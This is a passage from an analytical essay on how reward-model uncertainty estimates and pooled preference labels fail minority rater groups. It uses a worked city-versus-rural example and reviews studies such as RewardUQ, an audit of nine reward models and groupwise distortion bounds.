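Suppose 80% of city residents prefer answer A to answer B, 80% of rural residents prefer B, and the dataset has the usual 900 city labels and 25 rural ones. The pooled share in favour of A is 78.4%. Its standard error is 1.4 points, which is correct for a population that is 97% urban, as the labels are. At k = 2 the margin is under 3 points, but the estimate is wrong by 58 points for rural residents and by 28 points for patients as a whole, half of whom live in the countryside.

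One of the methods in *RewardUQ* shows how completely a pooled uncertainty estimate can ignore the raters. If z is the list of numbers that describes an answer, the uncertainty of its reward is

u(z) = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over all comparisons. z⁺ describes the chosen answer, z⁻ describes the rejected one, and λI is a constant that keeps the formula stable. Swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves every term unchanged, so the uncertainty depends on which answers people compared, but not on who compared them or which ones they chose. If city residents had judged the rural residents' 25 pairs, u would be the same. A separate fit for rural residents would have only 25 terms in its sum, so its uncertainty would be much larger.

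Ensembles, which measure uncertainty by the spread between several reward models, have a similar weakness. If each model trains on a random resample of the 925 labels, each resample contains about 25 rural labels, and the models' estimates of A's share differ by only a percentage point or two. The penalty is therefore small, and the result does not reflect the rural preference for B.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a result that explains why pooled labels can't reveal the problem. They assume that people's values are linear in the features of an answer and that the training comparisons resemble the choices the system will later face. Under these assumptions, a model trained on pooled labels affects everyone's welfare exactly as if it picked a random labeller for each choice and copied that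 person's decision. Only the share of labels for each answer matters, so a population in which everyone chooses A 78% of the time produces the same model as one in which 78% of people always choose A and 22% always choose B.

Ensemble members do not always agree. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the ten gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be harmless, because two models can rank every pair identically while one scores everything three points higher. *RewardUQ* recommends centring the scores for this reason. But random variation in training can also produce disagreement that centring does not remove, and pessimistic estimates then penalise it.

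Measured uncertainty need not be high where rural and city residents disagree. Uncertainty about who created Superman, for example, doesn't reflect a disagreement between groups. Banerjee and colleagues also assume in their theory that there is one true reward and that each model's error around it averages zero. Under that assumption, allowing for uncertainty in their three-option example cuts the chance of doing worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. But an error that arises because one group's labels dominate the data does not average zero, and retraining on the same labels repeats it.

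Combining reward models from different developers may not help much either. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared the average scores that eight leading reward models gave across demographic groups. One model's averages had a correlation above 0.8 with those of five others, and in some cases 0.99. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) likewise found that models are consistent in which groups' opinions they match better. The spread between models measures only the error they don't share, so it would mostly not reflect errors like these.

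### An audit of nine reward models

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured reward models' errors directly in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. They turned PRISM participants' ratings into pairs of answers and counted how often each of nine public reward models ranked a pair as the participant did. For each personal attribute, they calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement rates.

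| Attribute | Smallest gap, in points | Largest gap, in points | Models with a significant difference (of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 8 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 8 |
| Employment | 1.3 | 5.3 | 8 |

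The size of a gap between groups is a poor guide to how unfair a model is, because chance widens the gap when groups are small. If ten groups all had a true agreement rate of 60% and supplied 100 pairs each, the best and worst would differ by about 15 points on average by chance. One model's religion gap of 10.1 points was not statistically significant, while another's location gap of 5.1 points was highly significant. The tests may also overstate significance, because they treat pairs from the same participant as independent.

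Differences by ethnicity and location are hard to attribute to chance, but the audit can't show that a shortage of labels caused them. Li and colleagues suspect that labellers are unevenly spread across regions and religions, but they lack data on the backgrounds of the people whose labels trained the nine models. A model may also agree less with a group whose members disagree more among themselves. The audit used plain scores, so it can't show whether the models were less certain about the groups they matched worst, or whether a penalty would have helped those groups.

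The proposed repair, FaRM, retrains a reward model on pairs of answers to controversial questions. An AI model wrote the answers in the voices of different groups. Training pushes the two scores in each pair closer together, and a second term in the training objective limits how far the model changes. The average gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for another. On a standard benchmark, the first model lost 3 to 6 points in each category and the second lost 5 to 11.

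A smaller gap is not always an improvement, because a model that gave every answer the same score would have no gap. Li and colleagues report a more encouraging result, in which agreement rose for groups the models had matched poorly and sometimes fell slightly for others. But the repair adds no new information about what any group wants.

### What one person's labels do to others

Wojtowicz and colleagues define a participation externality as how much better or worse off one person is because another took part. To calculate it, they compare the system trained on everyone's labels with the one that would result had the second person not taken part, and value the difference by the first person's preferences.

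The same calculation works for groups. In the example, the pooled model gives A 78.4% of the time. Removing the rural labels would raise this to 80%, a change of 1.6 points, while removing the city labels would lower it to 20%, a change of 58 points. Each rural resident values B above A by 1.39 in Bradley–Terry units, so rural participation raises their expected value by about 0.02 and city participation lowers it by about 0.81. The second effect is 36 times the first, which matches the ratio of city to rural labels.

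The researchers applied the framework to 2,387 Community Alignment annotators, describing each person's preferences with 15 weights. Some people did worse than they would have with a system that chose at random, both under pooled training and when the system maximized average welfare. Setting a minimum for everyone's welfare removed this harm, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose. Most of that drop was due to a small number of people whose minimums were hard to meet.

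Those people may have unusual preferences, or the study may have measured them badly. It treats each person's 15 fitted weights as exact, although the median annotator in the dataset supplied only 67 comparisons. Someone whose weights are wrong by chance can look like an extreme dissenter, and enforcing the floor for that person would then make outcomes worse for everyone else because of an error. The study measures the effects of including people without testing how uncertainty about their weights changes the results. Repeating the analysis with confidence sets for each person would show how often such errors occur.

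### Calibration that holds only on average

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four common ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. One of its tests is calibration, which means that if a model gives many pairs a 70% chance that people prefer the first answer, people should prefer it in about 70% of those pairs. For the two models examined in detail, the average difference between predicted and actual rates was below 0.1. A second measure, which counts only how far the actual rate falls outside the predicted bounds, was below 0.01. No method was consistently best, and larger models tended to be overconfident.

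The second figure is less impressive than it looks, since bounds of 0% and 100% would score a perfect zero. Both figures are also averages over all the test pairs. In the example with 900 city labels and 25 rural ones, suppose the test data have the same mix as the training data. The pooled model predicts 78.4% for A, and 78.4% of the test labels favour A, so its overall calibration error is zero. But the error is 1.6 percentage points for the city group and 58 for the rural group.

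RewardUQ measures uncertainty, but its main results don't include calibration by rater group. Such a breakdown would mean little for UltraFeedback, one of its main training sets, because an AI model supplied the preferences. Li and colleagues measured agreement by group but not uncertainty.

An interval that contains the true reward 90% of the time overall may still miss it much more often for some kinds of answer. To avoid this, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a model to predict the whole range of likely ratings for each answer and widen the interval where ratings vary more. With enough data, and if each answer's ratings have a single peak, the interval contains the true reward at the target rate for nearly every request and answer.

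The guarantee doesn't apply to each kind of rater separately. Two groups with opposite preferences can produce two peaks in the distribution of ratings, which violates one of the method's assumptions. The method also chooses the shortest interval that meets the target, so a 90% interval can exclude every rating from a group that supplies under 3% of the ratings. A penalty based on the interval's width would then be small even though the system was entirely wrong about that group.

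A service that records where its raters live can detect large errors of this kind from only a few labels. With 25 rural labels on A and B, of which 20% favour A, the standard error is 8 points. The pooled prediction of 78.4% is more than seven standard errors above the rural share. Confirming a 10-point error would take about 100 rural labels or more.

### How many labels a guarantee needs

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, calculate what it takes to promise every group a good result. Each person compares two answers once, so the number of labels equals the number of people. The system learns a mix of answers for each combination of group memberships. The guarantee limits how strongly a group could prefer any single fixed mix to the one its members receive, measured as the chance that the alternative wins minus the chance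 that it loses. For group g, the limit is

8·√(R·H / n_g) + 8·R·H / n_g

where n_g is the expected number of people sampled from the group. If there are m possible answers, R is m − 1 when the system chooses useful pairs to ask about and m(m − 1)/2 when it picks pairs at random. H grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

Suppose there are two answers and two equally large groups, with 95% confidence and no restriction on how far the system may move from its reference policy. With fewer than about 580 people from a group, the formula gives a bound above 1, which is always true and therefore uninformative. Lowering the bound to 0.2 takes about 12,700 people from the group. With four answers, it takes about 42,000 if the system chooses the pairs and 85,000 if it doesn't. If a group makes up 1% of users, finding 12,700 members would require sampling well over a million people.

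The 25 rural labels are far fewer than any of these figures, but the formula covers the worst case. In one test, Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person. They divided the welfare each group would get from its best fixed mix by the welfare it received, so 1 means the two were equal and higher is worse. For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a standard method that pooled the comparisons and learned one mix for everybody. Serving the four coffees equally often gave 1.12, so the standard method was worse for the worst-served group than ignoring the comparisons.

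Even unlimited labels leave some loss in the worst case, because a choice between two answers reveals little about how strongly someone feels. If values run from 0 to 1 and a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 98% of the time, the guaranteed welfare approaches only about half of the best possible as labels increase. The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members share a favourite answer.

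Brodkey and colleagues don't subtract a margin for uncertainty, so their results don't show whether doing so would help or hurt a group with few preference labels. They also let the system give different groups different answers, which the health service's single assistant can't do.
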